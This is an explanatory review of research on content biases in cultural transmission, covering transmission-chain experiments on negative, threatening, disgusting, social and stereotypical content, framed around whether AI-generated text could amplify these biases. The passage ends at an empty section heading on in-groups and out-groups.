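# Which content biases AI-generated persuasion would amplify as beliefs pass between people

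## What a content bias is and how transmission chains measure it

A content bias is a tendency to notice, believe, remember or pass on some information more than other information because of its content, not its source. Psychologists and anthropologists have found such tendencies for bad news, gossip, moral outrage and ideas that break everyday expectations, such as a ghost that walks through walls. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, now write, summarize and rephrase messages that people repeat, and the models' own tendencies could make the favored content spread more or less.

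Researchers usually study content biases with a transmission chain, a laboratory version of the game of telephone. One person reads a story and retells it, a second person reads only that retelling and writes another, and so on. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, ran 360 such chains, each three people long. One story describes a disease outbreak at the fictional Saint Rika hospital in the United States. The outbreak is the largest in 25 years, with 500 cases, and its likely source is contaminated feces in the hospital's toilets. Each participant read the text, then rewrote it on a new screen as if telling the story to a friend.

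Acerbi then checked every retelling against a list of nine items from the original. The table applies that list to an invented chain, in which the first person misremembers 25 years as 20, the second drops the names, and the third writes only that 300 people caught something from the toilets in a hospital.

| Item in the original | First retelling | Second retelling | Third retelling |
|---|---|---|---|
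| Name of the disease | yes | no | no |
| In the United States | yes | yes | no |
| In a hospital | yes | yes | yes |
| Name of the hospital | yes | no | no |
| Largest outbreak in some number of years | yes | yes | no |
| The number of years is 25 | no | no | no |
| Some number of cases | yes | yes | yes |
| The number of cases is 500 | yes | yes | no |
| Source of the outbreak | yes | yes | yes |
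| Retention | 8/9 = 0.89 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 3/9 = 0.33 |

Retention is the proportion of the original items still present after a given number of retellings. The denominator is always nine, so items the first two people left out also lower the third person's retention.

Retention falls in practically every chain, so detecting a bias requires comparing two versions of a story. Acerbi paired each story with a neutral version that changed one detail (in the neutral hospital story, the disease spreads when one person touches another) and ran 60 chains with each version. If the version with the feces keeps more of its items at the same point in the chain, the detail presumably helped. A second coder, who did not know the predictions, also scored half of the chains, and the two coders agreed on 94% of their judgments.

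The results of a transmission chain can depend on what researchers count. Acerbi counted the whole story, assuming that one gripping detail makes the rest easier to remember. Counting only the detail that differed between the two versions of a story removed the advantage of threatening content and gave disgusting content one. So a claim that some kind of content "survives better" can mean that the content itself survives or that it helps the rest of the story survive.

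### Content, speakers and algorithms

*Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) contrasts content biases with context biases, which lead people to copy particular individuals or to copy under particular circumstances. Context biases include prestige bias, a preference for learning from people of high standing, and conformity, a disproportionate tendency to copy the majority. Someone who believes a rumor because a doctor repeated it, or because everyone at work believes it, shows a context bias. So would a reader who trusted a text more or less after learning that a machine wrote it.

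*Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021) measured both kinds of bias in one experiment. British and American participants heard two newly written creation stories, one in a high-prestige accent and one in a low-prestige accent. After each story they played a memory game for about five minutes and then retold the story aloud. The coding was much finer than Acerbi's. Coders checked each retelling for about 270 propositions, small units of meaning that consist roughly of a verb and the things it relates, and accepted synonyms and changes of order. The prestigious accent affected recall, but social, survival-related and negative content had a significantly larger effect, as did content that broke expectations about biology. Each participant retold a story only once, so this was not a chain, and an accent is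 a fairly weak sign of status compared with a title or a reputation. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the speaker matters most.

A content bias is different from "algorithmic bias", which usually means that a computer system treats some groups of people unfairly, as when a hiring program marks down applications from women. In "content bias", the word has its statistical sense of a departure from randomness and implies no fault in anyone. A good memory for dangers, for example, may serve people well.

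### From Bartlett to cultural evolution

Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, devised the chain method and published it in 1932. In his chapter on it, *Experiments on Remembering* (1995 reprint), he observed that a rumor, story or decorative design reaches its final form in a group through many people's successive reactions. Tests of one person's memory could not show this process, so he passed the material from person to person.

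Bartlett's material ranged from Native American folk tales to reports of sporting events. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) recounts that the texts became much shorter, until only the gist remained. They also became more coherent and more familiar. Supernatural episodes that made no sense to the English participants dropped out or turned into something more ordinary. Bartlett concluded that people rarely reproduce what they have read. They keep an overall impression and rebuild the rest around knowledge they already have, which he called a schema.

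Others repeated and extended the work for about twenty years, and then the method went out of fashion. It came back around 2000, when researchers updated it to modern experimental standards and began using it to study cultural evolution. That field treats cultural change as broadly Darwinian: beliefs and practices vary, some catch on better than others, and people inherit them by learning from one another. Mesoudi and Whiten argue that chains are particularly suited to studying what kind of information people transmit, while other designs are better for studying whom they copy. Their provisional list of content biases in 2008 included social information, gender stereotypes and counterintuitive ideas.

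### Two accounts of why content changes

Suppose a population ends up telling mostly frightening stories. People may have heard many stories and repeated the frightening ones, which is selection. Or they may have made whatever they heard a bit more frightening when they retold it, which is transformation. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) illustrates the difference with baby names and Cinderella. Parents pick a name from the existing stock and copy it exactly, so names become more or less common through selection. Nobody retells Cinderella word for word, yet the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep coming back because tellers who garble the story tend to do so in the same direction. The anthropologist Dan Sperber used the term "cultural attractor" for a form toward which content drifts when people repeatedly transform it, whatever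 form it started in. Identifying an attractor doesn't explain the drift, so researchers still have to look for what causes people to change the content in that direction.

Loanwords show how strong the drift can be. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of English words borrowed into Hawaiian, where b and f become p, r becomes l, and several consonants, including t, d, s and g, become k. The paper's simulations also show that a population of items can settle into a stable cluster without faithful copying or selection, if the changes tend in the same direction.

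Selection and transformation are hard to tell apart because either can make the same content spread. *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) presents a simple model in which each person holds a value between 0 and 100, and the population starts near 10. Each newcomer copies the person with the highest value in the previous generation with probability *s*, and otherwise copies someone from that generation at random. The newcomer then changes the copied value by a random amount, and a parameter β skews these changes upward. Selection alone (*s* above zero, β at zero) drives the population toward 100, and so does transformation alone (β above zero, *s* at zero). In the model, though, selection works faster in a large population, which offers more versions to choose from, while population size makes no difference to transformation.

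Researchers disagree about whether selection or retelling has the greater effect when the two conflict. Acerbi and Mesoudi illustrate the debate with beliefs about the moon, which people may see as a being with intentions or as a big rock. In a model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, even a weak preference for copying people who believe in the rock leads everyone to that belief, however strong the pull of the other idea. Nicolas Claidière and Sperber replied that the model assumes its result, because the belief people prefer to copy is itself an attractor. If a society most admired a mixture of the two views, selection would draw people toward the mixture, but retelling would move them to whichever pure view was nearer. This seems more realistic, and it means that the views a society most admires can differ from those that end up circulating.

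Chains are of limited use for distinguishing selection from transformation. Mesoudi points out that most chain experiments can detect only transformation, because each participant receives a single version and cannot choose between versions. The coding makes the two even harder to distinguish. On a checklist like the one for the hospital story, a retelling that keeps three items and drops six looks like selection among items, while anyone comparing whole stories would say that the story had changed. A checklist of original items also has no row for anything a participant adds. Mesoudi cites an experiment on bloodletting in which stories about accidental cuts turned into stories about a medical treatment, a change that a checklist would record as a loss.

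### The stages of transmission

A chain also leaves out most of what people do with messages in ordinary life. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas made this criticism in 2014 and split transmission into three phases, which they called choose-to-receive, encode-and-retrieve and choose-to-transmit. Stubbersfield traces the idea back to work on rumor from 1947. Belief has no phase of its own in the scheme. Stubbersfield brings it in as a reason why people might select a message, since they tend to find negatively framed statements more credible. Where the subject is persuasion, belief is often the very outcome at issue, and it needs separate treatment. That makes four stages:

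1. Choosing to receive a message, for instance by picking one headline over another.
2. Believing it, which researchers measure with ratings of truth or with a change of opinion.
3. Remembering and retelling it, the stage that a chain measures.
4. Choosing to pass it on.

Uptake means success at any one of these stages. The word is of little use unless the writer names the stage, because people can remember a story they think is false or forward one they have barely read.

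A standard chain tests almost nothing but the third stage, because participants have to read and retell the text, and nobody asks whether they believe it. Clicking "share", by contrast, takes only willingness. The button makes a perfect copy, so the person doesn't need to remember the text or be good at retelling it and, as Acerbi notes, may not even need to understand it.

Acerbi tested this gap by showing the same stories to 1,200 other people and asking whether they would share them, either anonymously on a large network or with friends. They said they would in only 27% of cases when anonymous and 18% among friends. Threatening content, which had done better than its neutral version in the transmission chains, had no clear advantage in sharing. This may be partly because sharing is public. People use it to protect their reputation or show which side they are on, and the news they read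 most generally differs from the news they share most.

It is still unclear whether content biases are stronger when people retell material or when they choose what to read and pass on. Acerbi's results weakly suggest that they are stronger in retelling, but the study used only one story for each kind of content and asked about hypothetical sharing. Acerbi and Mesoudi interpret Eriksson and Coultas's experiments on disgusting stories as evidence that the biases are stronger in choosing. In those experiments, the milder material disappeared completely when people could only choose what to read and pass on, but some of it survived when they could only retell it.

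### Where language models come in, and what "amplify" means

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. Post-training is further training, usually to make the model's answers score well. People can score the answers, but that is slow, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the scores. A score may reflect how much a reader likes an answer or how far it will change the reader's mind, so it can measure uptake at one stage.

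Both accounts of cultural change, selection and transformation, also apply to AI-generated text. Post-training resembles selection because the model produces many different answers and the training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Transformation may occur in an AI relay, where a text passes through one or more models before a person reads it. Each model takes the place of a participant in the chain and may change the text it receives.

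A model amplifies a kind of content if it raises that content's share of the message above what it would be if only people had written and passed it on. Suppose a report has four negative items and six neutral ones, so 40% of it is negative, and a chain of people ends with three of each, or 50%. If a chain that includes a model ends with three negative items and one neutral one, the share is 75%, and the model has amplified negativity even though no more negative items survived than in the human chain. A model that reproduced all ten items would leave the share at 40%, so the message would be less negative than the human chain's despite keeping one more negative item. A chain that ended at 45% would be more negative than the report but less negative than the human chain, so comparing it only with the report would wrongly suggest amplification. To show amplification, a study therefore needs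 a human chain that starts from the same text and runs for the same number of steps.

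## Negative, threatening and disgusting content

Bad news, warnings and disgusting stories are often all labeled "negative", though people may have different reasons for repeating each. Bad news is any report of something unwelcome. A warning, which researchers call threat-related information, describes a danger that the listener might meet and avoid. Disgusting content provokes revulsion, typically at things that can carry disease, such as feces or rotting food. A hair dye that fades in a week is bad news for the buyer, while one that burns the scalp is also a threat. A story about someone eating a live worm on a bet is disgusting but doesn't warn of any danger. The story of the outbreak at the Saint Rika hospital, with its contaminated toilets, is all three, which makes experiments with such stories hard to interpret.

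Researchers usually explain these preferences by evolution, but their explanations make different predictions. If people evolved a general negativity bias because avoiding harm was usually more urgent than pursuing a gain, it would help any unwelcome news spread. A bias toward threats would help the warning about the burning dye but do little for the complaint about the fading one. If disgust evolved to keep people away from disease, it should help stories about contamination in particular.

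### Bad news in retelling

Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017), in *The sky is falling*, ran 92 transmission chains of four people each, using a story with clearly good, clearly bad and ambiguous events. A doctor asking a patient to come back and discuss test results, for example, would be ambiguous. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and the further the story traveled, the more often people retold the ambiguous events as bad. So a story can become gloomier even if nobody forgets anything, because retellers interpret ambiguous events negatively. Where more of the bad events survived, the ambiguous ones were also more likely to turn bad, which the researchers take as a sign of one general bias.

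The researchers had expected anxious people to pass on more bad news, but showing participants videos that raised or lowered their anxiety made no difference. Piers Kelly raised a more serious doubt in Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), an online discussion of the paper, when he asked what would have happened if participants had believed the story was true. People who think they are retelling fiction may keep the bad events because trouble makes for a good plot. They might be more willing to drop those events from a true story, even if that made it dull.

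Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, used a real subject, the antibacterial agent triclosan, whose safety is disputed. The first person in each of 15 chains read media articles about its benefits and harms, then discussed triclosan with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers tracked 61 pieces of information through these conversations. They also marked each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan.

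Very little of the information lasted. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second person and three reached the last, all distorted. The chains also grew less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first message was missing from another's, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%. The overall verdict on triclosan lasted much better, and people late in a chain heard a fairly clear message that it was dangerous. Positive and negative statements both became rarer, but the positive ones disappeared faster, so negative statements made up a growing share of what was left.

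Moussaïd and colleagues attribute this to people's existing opinions. Most participants kept more of the negative statements than of the positive ones, but some did the opposite, and those who considered triclosan riskier tended to tilt the message further toward harm. The correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners then moved toward whatever they heard, which the paper models as

new opinion = old opinion + *s* × (message − old opinion).

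Opinions run from 0 (no risk) to 1 (high risk), and a message's score is the negative share of its positive and negative statements. After hearing a message, a person closes a fraction *s* of the gap between their opinion and that score, and *s* was about 0.45 in the experiment. Someone who starts at 0.65 and hears a message that is 85% negative moves to 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.74, and this new opinion affects how negative their next message is.

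This model has no built-in preference for bad news. The simulated messages became more alarming because the simulated people, whom the researchers matched to their participants, were somewhat worried to begin with (0.65 on average). With other starting opinions, messages could end up strongly positive after 50 retellings. A chain that grows more negative may therefore reflect a preference for bad news, or only the negative expectations of the people in it. The second explanation fits Bebbington and colleagues' results less well, because their story was invented and participants had no prior opinion about its events, although people may also have gloomy expectations about life in general.

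### Warnings about products

Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer distinguished threats from other negative information in *Origins of sinister rumors* (2018). According to the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), Blaine and Boyer wrote short descriptions of hair dye, running shoes and acne medication. Each description had two sentences about a danger, two about some other fault and four neutral ones. Twenty-five people read the eight sentences and chose seven to pass on. The next 25 chose six of those seven, and after five rounds three sentences remained.

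The dangers survived best, ahead of the other faults and far ahead of the neutral sentences. This held even when Blaine and Boyer described the dangers as rare or gave their probability as 2%. When another version added benefits that occurred "almost always" or 95% of the time, the dangers survived only slightly better than the benefits. This result is much weaker than the comparison with ordinary faults and suggests that people were partly choosing what a buyer would find useful.

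Blaine and Boyer also asked people which statements they would like to know more about. People wanted to know more about the unlikely dangers 63% of the time, compared with 38% for other faults and 34% for likely benefits. People may supply warnings partly because doing so makes them look good. In *Threat-related information suggests competence*, Boyer and Parren had participants compare two sources of information, only one of which mentioned a danger. Participants tended to judge the source that mentioned the danger more knowledgeable. If warnings have this effect, a bias toward threatening content could also produce a context bias, by giving people who issue warnings more standing than they have earned.

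Unlike in ordinary transmission chains, participants in these experiments selected sentences and didn't have to recall them, as Stubbersfield points out, so the experiments measure what people choose to pass on. Participants also had to pass something on, so they might have kept the warning because dropping it felt irresponsible, even if they had no wish to bring up the subject.

### The same stories retold and shared

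Acerbi compared bad news, threats and disgust using the same two methods, transmission chains and a sharing experiment. The chains had 1,080 British participants. In the sharing experiment, 1,200 people each read all three stories, some in a neutral version and some in a version with the bad news, threat or disgust, and imagined posting them anonymously or to friends.

| Content, compared with its neutral version | Retelling | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
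|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Advantage | Advantage (odds 1.9 times as high) | Advantage (odds 1.8 times as high) |
| Threatening | Advantage | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Disgusting | No clear difference | Disadvantage (odds 0.7 times as high) | No clear difference |

The odds are the number of people who would share a story for each person who would not. They follow from Acerbi's regression coefficients. For example, the coefficient for negative content in anonymous sharing was 0.644, and e^0.644 is about 1.9.

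Negative content did best, but its test may have been easier. When Acerbi had people rate the stories, the negative one differed more from its neutral version than the other two did from theirs. There was no positive version, so the experiment shows that bad news beats neutral news but didn't compare it with good news. The disadvantage for disgust is shaky because its *p*-value was 0.046, barely under the usual cutoff of 0.05, and with six comparisons in the sharing experiment, one such result could easily be chance.

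Blaine and Boyer found an advantage for threats, while Acerbi found none in sharing, possibly because their participants faced different decisions. Blaine and Boyer's participants had to pass on a product description and could only choose what to leave out, whereas Acerbi's could decline to share the story at all, and most did. People may keep a warning over other details when they retell a report, yet have little reason to post it.

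### Disgust

Eriksson and Coultas had earlier found that disgust helped urban legends at every stage they tested. People preferred to read the more disgusting versions, remembered them better and were more willing to pass them on. Stubbersfield's review adds two results that make this advantage look less general. When Eriksson, Coultas and a third researcher repeated the work in 2016, Americans again preferred to share disgusting stories, but Indian participants preferred happy and surprising ones and recalled disgusting ones no better than others. In transmission chains that Stubbersfield ran with two colleagues, the legends that people retold most faithfully were those that stirred the strongest emotion, whichever emotion it was.

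One possible reason Acerbi found no advantage is that both versions of the hospital story described an outbreak of an infectious disease, so even the "neutral" one may have triggered people's wariness of infection. The scoring also mattered, since the disgusting version did have an advantage when Acerbi counted only the detail that differed between versions. This fits memory research that Stubbersfield cites, in which people remembered disgusting images better than frightening ones that were about equally unpleasant and arousing. So people probably do remember the feces, but not much more of the rest of the story than they otherwise would.

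Acerbi suggests that people may find some content gripping but not want to share it. The only sign of such reluctance was in the anonymous condition, which counts against embarrassment as the explanation, because embarrassment should have been stronger among friends. The type of story may matter more. Disgust is often the whole point of an urban legend, whereas the hospital story reads like a news item, and people might want different things from the two.

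### Why people might believe warnings too easily

Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, tested whether participants believed what they read, which none of the experiments above did. They proposed an evolutionary reason why people would be more willing to believe claims about hazards than claims about benefits.

People depend on knowledge that they can't check for themselves, such as which plants are poisonous, so they may reject a true claim or accept a false one. With a hazard, rejecting a true warning may lead to injury or death, while accepting a false one leads only to some unnecessary caution. Manufacturers of smoke detectors face the same trade-off. No affordable detector is perfectly accurate, so they make detectors oversensitive, and people put up with alarms over burnt toast.

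Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *M* the harm from ignoring a true warning and *F* the harm from heeding a false one. Heeding the warning is the better bet when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the case when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If *M* is 99 times as large as *F*, it is better to heed any warning with more than a 1% chance of being true, although nearly all warnings close to that threshold will be false. Claims about benefits have no such consistent imbalance, since missing a good fishing spot may be better or worse than wasting a trip to a bad one.

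The argument supports acting on warnings, but people can do that without believing them, just as they wear seat belts without expecting to crash. Natural selection may have produced caution by making people believe warnings, but that is an additional assumption, and it needs evidence that people rate warnings as more likely to be true.

Fessler and colleagues took ten facts and worded each as a hazard or as a benefit. An invented example is "3% of hikers on this trail get hurt" and "97% of hikers on this trail finish it unhurt". They presented the statements as excerpts from news media and asked 202 American volunteers to rate how true each one was from 1 to 7. The hazard versions averaged 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. A second study with 977 people found nearly the same gap, 4.59 against 4.16. The psychologist Benjamin Hilbig had already found similar results in Germany using negatively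 and positively worded statements.

The gap was slightly larger among people who saw the world as dangerous, but that relationship was very weak and could run in either direction. Using equivalent statements is a good way to rule out differences in what people already knew. But the two wordings also suggest different motives, since one sounds like a warning and the other like a recommendation. Fessler and colleagues accept this and consider it part of how the bias works. A simpler explanation is that readers have learned to distrust anything that sounds like an advertisement.

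The researchers then looked for the same imbalance in what people already tell one another. Coders rated 220 popular urban legends, identifying a hazard in 78% of ratings and a benefit in 24%. For 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures, the figures were 62% and 42%. This pattern could arise because people believe claims about hazards more readily, remember them better or are more willing to talk about them, and Fessler and colleagues say they can't separate the contributions. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which stories about hazards make people feel vulnerable, which makes them believe more such stories, so alarm grows even though the world is no more dangerous.

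### Negative headlines and clicks

The best evidence on what people choose to read comes from Upworthy, a website known for its clickbait. Upworthy wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to visitors at random and recorded the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analyzed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines shown more than 205 million times. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

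These effects are small. The average headline drew clicks from 1.39% of viewers, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%, or roughly 30 extra clicks per 100,000 views. Other features of a headline could matter far more. Four headlines for the same story all contained a negative word, yet their click rates ranged from 0.66% to 1.10%. Counting words is also a crude way to measure tone. "Pretty" was among the most common positive words, but it often just means "fairly".

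Sad words raised clicks, joyful and fearful words lowered them, and angry words had no clear effect. The result for fear fits poorly with the idea that people seek out threats, although a frightening word is not the same as a warning. Blaine and Boyer's participants had asked for more information about dangers, whereas Upworthy's readers seem to have avoided headlines that sounded scary.

Matias (2024), who had helped publish the Upworthy archive, later reported that 22% of its tests may not have assigned headlines at random, probably because a caching service showed everyone the same headline for a while before switching to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results.

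The finding may not apply to other websites. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* combines more than 150,000 headline experiments, including tests from 398 news platforms around the world, and finds that negative wording had no average effect on engagement across those platforms, raising it on some and lowering it on others. Further experiments traced the difference to what readers wanted. People looking for credible information took negative wording as a sign of manipulation and engaged less, while the same wording could appeal to people reading for enjoyment. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity Biases Online*, followed about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found evidence that some people are consistently more drawn to negative news than others. Upworthy's audience in 2013 to 2015 probably did prefer negative headlines, but this preference no longer seems to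 be general among news readers.

### Does bad news spread more than good news?

Bad news may spread simply because it is exciting. Psychologists distinguish valence, how pleasant or unpleasant something is, from arousal, how strongly it stirs people. A last-minute rescue is pleasant and arousing, while a gloomy economic forecast is unpleasant and often dull. Acerbi cites Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman's 2012 paper *What Makes Online Content Viral?* as evidence that emotional content spreads online whether it is positive or negative. If arousal is the cause, an experiment whose bad events are more dramatic than its good ones will wrongly seem to show a preference for bad news.

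Arousal can account for some of the results on retelling, including Stubbersfield's chains of urban legends, but not all of them, because Berl and colleagues found that negative but not positive emotional content helped recall. Arousal is even worse at explaining what people choose to click on or pass on. At Upworthy, sadness, a low-arousal emotion, raised clicks, and fear, a high-arousal one, lowered them. In *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions*, Van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues (2018) found that people more often chose to pass on short texts that were positive and calm. Boyer, who was also on that team, has therefore found a preference for threats when people choose among sentences about a product and almost the reverse when they choose among stories.

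The audience may explain part of this. People have long been reluctant to deliver bad news, because it upsets the listener and reflects badly on the speaker. Stubbersfield reports that participants in a study by van Leeuwen and colleagues preferred positive texts when the audience was strangers and negative ones only when it was friends. Stubbersfield also reviews an experiment by Nicolas Fay and colleagues, in which negative content had an advantage when people passed on a text with no audience or an absent one, but not when the receiver was present. Most online experiments resemble the setting with no audience, so they may overstate how much bad news people pass on in conversation.

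Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) looked at links to news articles that people posted on social media and found that negative articles were shared more (*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*). Cambridge Judge Business School's *why social media users like sharing negative news* describes people doing this despite their reluctance to share negative content. Journalists may also write more negative articles if those get shared more, which would add to the bad news in circulation without any change in readers' preferences.

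Reassurance can spread faster than a warning when the warning might call for costly action. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* (2020), participants could tell their network neighbors that they were safe or in danger from a simulated disaster. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. In the follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (2022), people played repeated rounds. In rounds with a disaster, false reassurances reached more people than true warnings at first, but fewer from the second round on. This is a counterexample to the smoke-detector argument, since people who had not yet experienced a disaster were not especially quick to raise the alarm.

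### The evidence at each stage

The idea that negative content spreads more than positive content is best supported when people retell material. It is least reliable when they choose what to pass on, because the effect can reverse depending on the audience. Studies of belief consistently find that people believe claims about hazards more readily, but this evidence depends heavily on experiments that change only the wording of a claim.

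| Stage | Bad news | Threats | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing to receive | More clicks at Upworthy, no average effect across 398 platforms | People asked for more about product dangers, but fearful words reduced clicks | People preferred disgusting urban legends, in one set of experiments |
| Believing | Negative wording makes statements somewhat more believable | About 0.4 points more believable than benefits on a seven-point scale | Not tested in these experiments |
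| Remembering and retelling | Advantage over positive and neutral content | Advantage for the whole story, but not for the threatening detail alone | Advantage for the disgusting detail, less clearly for the whole story |
| Choosing to pass on | Depends on the audience and setting | People keep warnings in a message, but may not share the message more | Advantage among Americans sharing urban legends, not in India or in Acerbi's experiment |

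## Social information, gossip and stereotypes

People remember information about other people well even when nothing bad has happened. In this research, social information means information about how other people deal with one another. Gossip is social information about intense relationships, such as an affair, so a story about two neighbors sharing a lawnmower is social information but not gossip. Some researchers define gossip more broadly. *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity* (Hess and Hagen, 2006) uses the word for any personal conversation about behavior that affects someone's reputation.

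### The Nancy experiments

Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006), in *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission*, tested whether social information survives retelling better than other information. In their first experiment, ten chains of four people passed on three short texts. One was about Nancy, a student having an affair with her married professor, one was about her studies and career plans, and one described Denver. The text about the affair survived best, but it was also the only one with a plot. For the second experiment, they therefore wrote texts in which each event led to the next, and added one about an ordinary social encounter.

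| Kind of text | What happens in it |
|---|---|
| Gossip | Nancy is pregnant by the professor, who now refuses to see her. She tells his wife, who leaves him. |
| Everyday social | Nancy can't find the swimming pool. She asks an old man, who asks a bus driver, who tells her the way. |
| Individual | Nancy's alarm clock breaks. She oversleeps, runs to a lecture and finds the room empty. |
| Physical | Hot, dry summers in Colorado lead to forest fires, and the smoke adds to global warming. |

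Both social texts did better than the other two, with no significant difference between them. The trip to the pool survived about as well as the affair, so scandal doesn't seem to be necessary. (A later experiment in which GPT-3, a language model, did the retelling found a stronger effect of gossip.)

A master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, *Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), pointed out another difference between the texts. Nancy reaches the pool and gets her revenge on the professor, but she misses the lecture, and people may simply prefer stories in which the main character succeeds. Its experiment, again with ten chains of four, included a version in which Nancy borrows a bike and arrives on time. Her success made no significant difference. Gossip did much better than the everyday social text, but there was no clear gap between social and non-social stories.

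This was a student project with altered texts and more lenient scoring, so it doesn't overturn the original result. Other experiments, including Berl and colleagues' with creation stories, also support an advantage for social content. But Mesoudi and colleagues used only one text of each kind in each experiment and called for a replication with other texts. A clever solution may matter as much as the number of people involved. In the dissertation's experiment, 84% of the participants who remembered a successful Nancy story remembered how she solved her problem, even if they recalled little else.

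### The social brain argument

Mesoudi and colleagues based their prediction on the social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved their intelligence more to manage relationships than to find food or cope with the physical environment. In support of this, primates that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Robin Dunbar has argued that human language evolved to help people keep track of one another and maintain bonds in large groups. If both ideas are right, human memory should favor information about who did what with whom.

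The argument predicts this result, but people's lifelong practice at following other people's affairs could also explain it. Bartlett's participants rebuilt stories around what they already knew, and most people know more about asking for directions than about forest fires. Dunbar's account of language suggests that gossip should have an extra advantage over everyday social content, but the two did equally well.

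### Urban legends

An evolutionary argument can equally predict a good memory for poison and predators. In *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015) compared social information with survival information using six real urban legends. In one social legend, a student meets the man she has been having cybersex with and discovers that he is her father. In one survival legend, spiders nest in a girl's unwashed beehive hairdo and kill her. Two legends combined both kinds of information. In one of these, a serial killer lures women outside with a recording of a crying baby. Each of 20 three-person chains passed on one legend of each type and a passage about the geology of Cheddar Gorge in England.

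Participants retained more of the social legends than of the survival legends, and more of the survival legends than of the geology material. Legends that combined social and survival information did no better than purely social ones, so adding danger to a story about people didn't make it more memorable. Participants didn't know anyone would read what they typed, which suggests the social advantage came from memory rather than a wish to entertain.

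The researchers then asked 30 other students to rank the legends' headlines by how much they wanted to read each story, and to rank the full legends by how much they wanted to pass each one on. Neither ranking differed significantly between the types of legend. The particular story mattered more than its type, as the cybersex headline had an average rank of 2.8 for reading, while the headline of the other social legend, about a man caught naked at his surprise birthday party, had 4.2.

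This is fairly weak evidence that people have no preference for social content. The sample was small, participants only imagined passing a story on, and the geology passage wasn't among the choices. The rankings show no preference for social legends over other legends, but people may still prefer gossip to dry facts. McGuigan and Cubillo, in *Information transmission in young children*, gave a few 10- and 11-year-olds a piece of gossip and a piece of general knowledge each, then let both spread through their groups. The children passed on the gossip more often.

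### Stereotypes

A story can keep its plot while its characters become more conventional. In one of Stubbersfield and colleagues' chains, a participant made the boss in the birthday legend a woman. The next participant, who had not seen the original, changed the boss back to a man.

In *Maintaining cultural stereotypes in the serial reproduction of narratives*, Kashima (2000) had chains of five people retell a story about a man and a woman. Some details fitted gender stereotypes, and others, such as the man cleaning the house, contradicted them. Early in the chains, people sometimes reproduced the contradictory details better, but toward the end they always reproduced the stereotypical ones better.

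This reversal may seem odd, since the details that individuals remember best should also last longest. But once someone drops a surprising detail, nobody later in the chain is likely to guess it, whereas people can easily guess a conventional one. Suppose that each person keeps a surprising detail 80% of the time and a conventional one 70% of the time, but that 20% of the people who receive a story without the conventional detail put it back. If the conventional detail is present with probability *p*, the next retelling contains it with probability

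0.7*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*).

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the surprising detail leads the conventional one by 80% to 70% after one retelling but trails it by 33% to 42% after five. In a longer chain, the surprising detail would disappear, while the conventional one would level off at 40%. The mechanism fits Kashima's explanation that groups tend to retain the information their members share.

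Lyons and Kashima (2006), in *Maintaining stereotypes in communication*, ran 20 four-person chains and found that stereotypical details gained an advantage only when participants intended to communicate the story to someone. Memory alone was not enough to produce the bias. People often adjust what they say to what they think the listener knows and expects, which may favor stereotypical details. In *Transmitting stereotype-relevant information in conversation*, Chinese undergraduates talking face to face also passed on more stereotypical than contradictory information. They did so whether they were retelling a story about a football player or a research report about the men of the Tchambuli people, so the bias isn't limited to material that people take for fiction.

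Memory can produce stereotypes too, at least when the task is hard. Dallimore, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Many mickles make a muckle*, asked participants to learn the personalities of eight women and eight men. Each character had two stereotypically feminine traits, two masculine and two neutral, and the women and men began with identical sets. Each participant's answers, including the mistakes, became the next participant's material, and nobody knew they were in a chain. After only four people, the traits attributed to the women had become markedly more feminine and those attributed to the men more masculine. The effect was stronger when the characters had a stereotypically male or female occupation.

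The two findings are compatible if people use stereotypes to fill gaps in their memory. Remembering six traits for each of sixteen people, or 96 pairings, requires far more guessing than remembering a short story. Guesses can even create new stereotypes. *How societal stereotypes might form and evolve via cumulative cultural evolution* (Martin, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) describes chains of participants who learned and passed on the traits of imaginary aliens, which were randomly assigned at the start. By the end of one chain, green aliens were arrogant and pushy and red ones were shy.

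### One's own group and other groups

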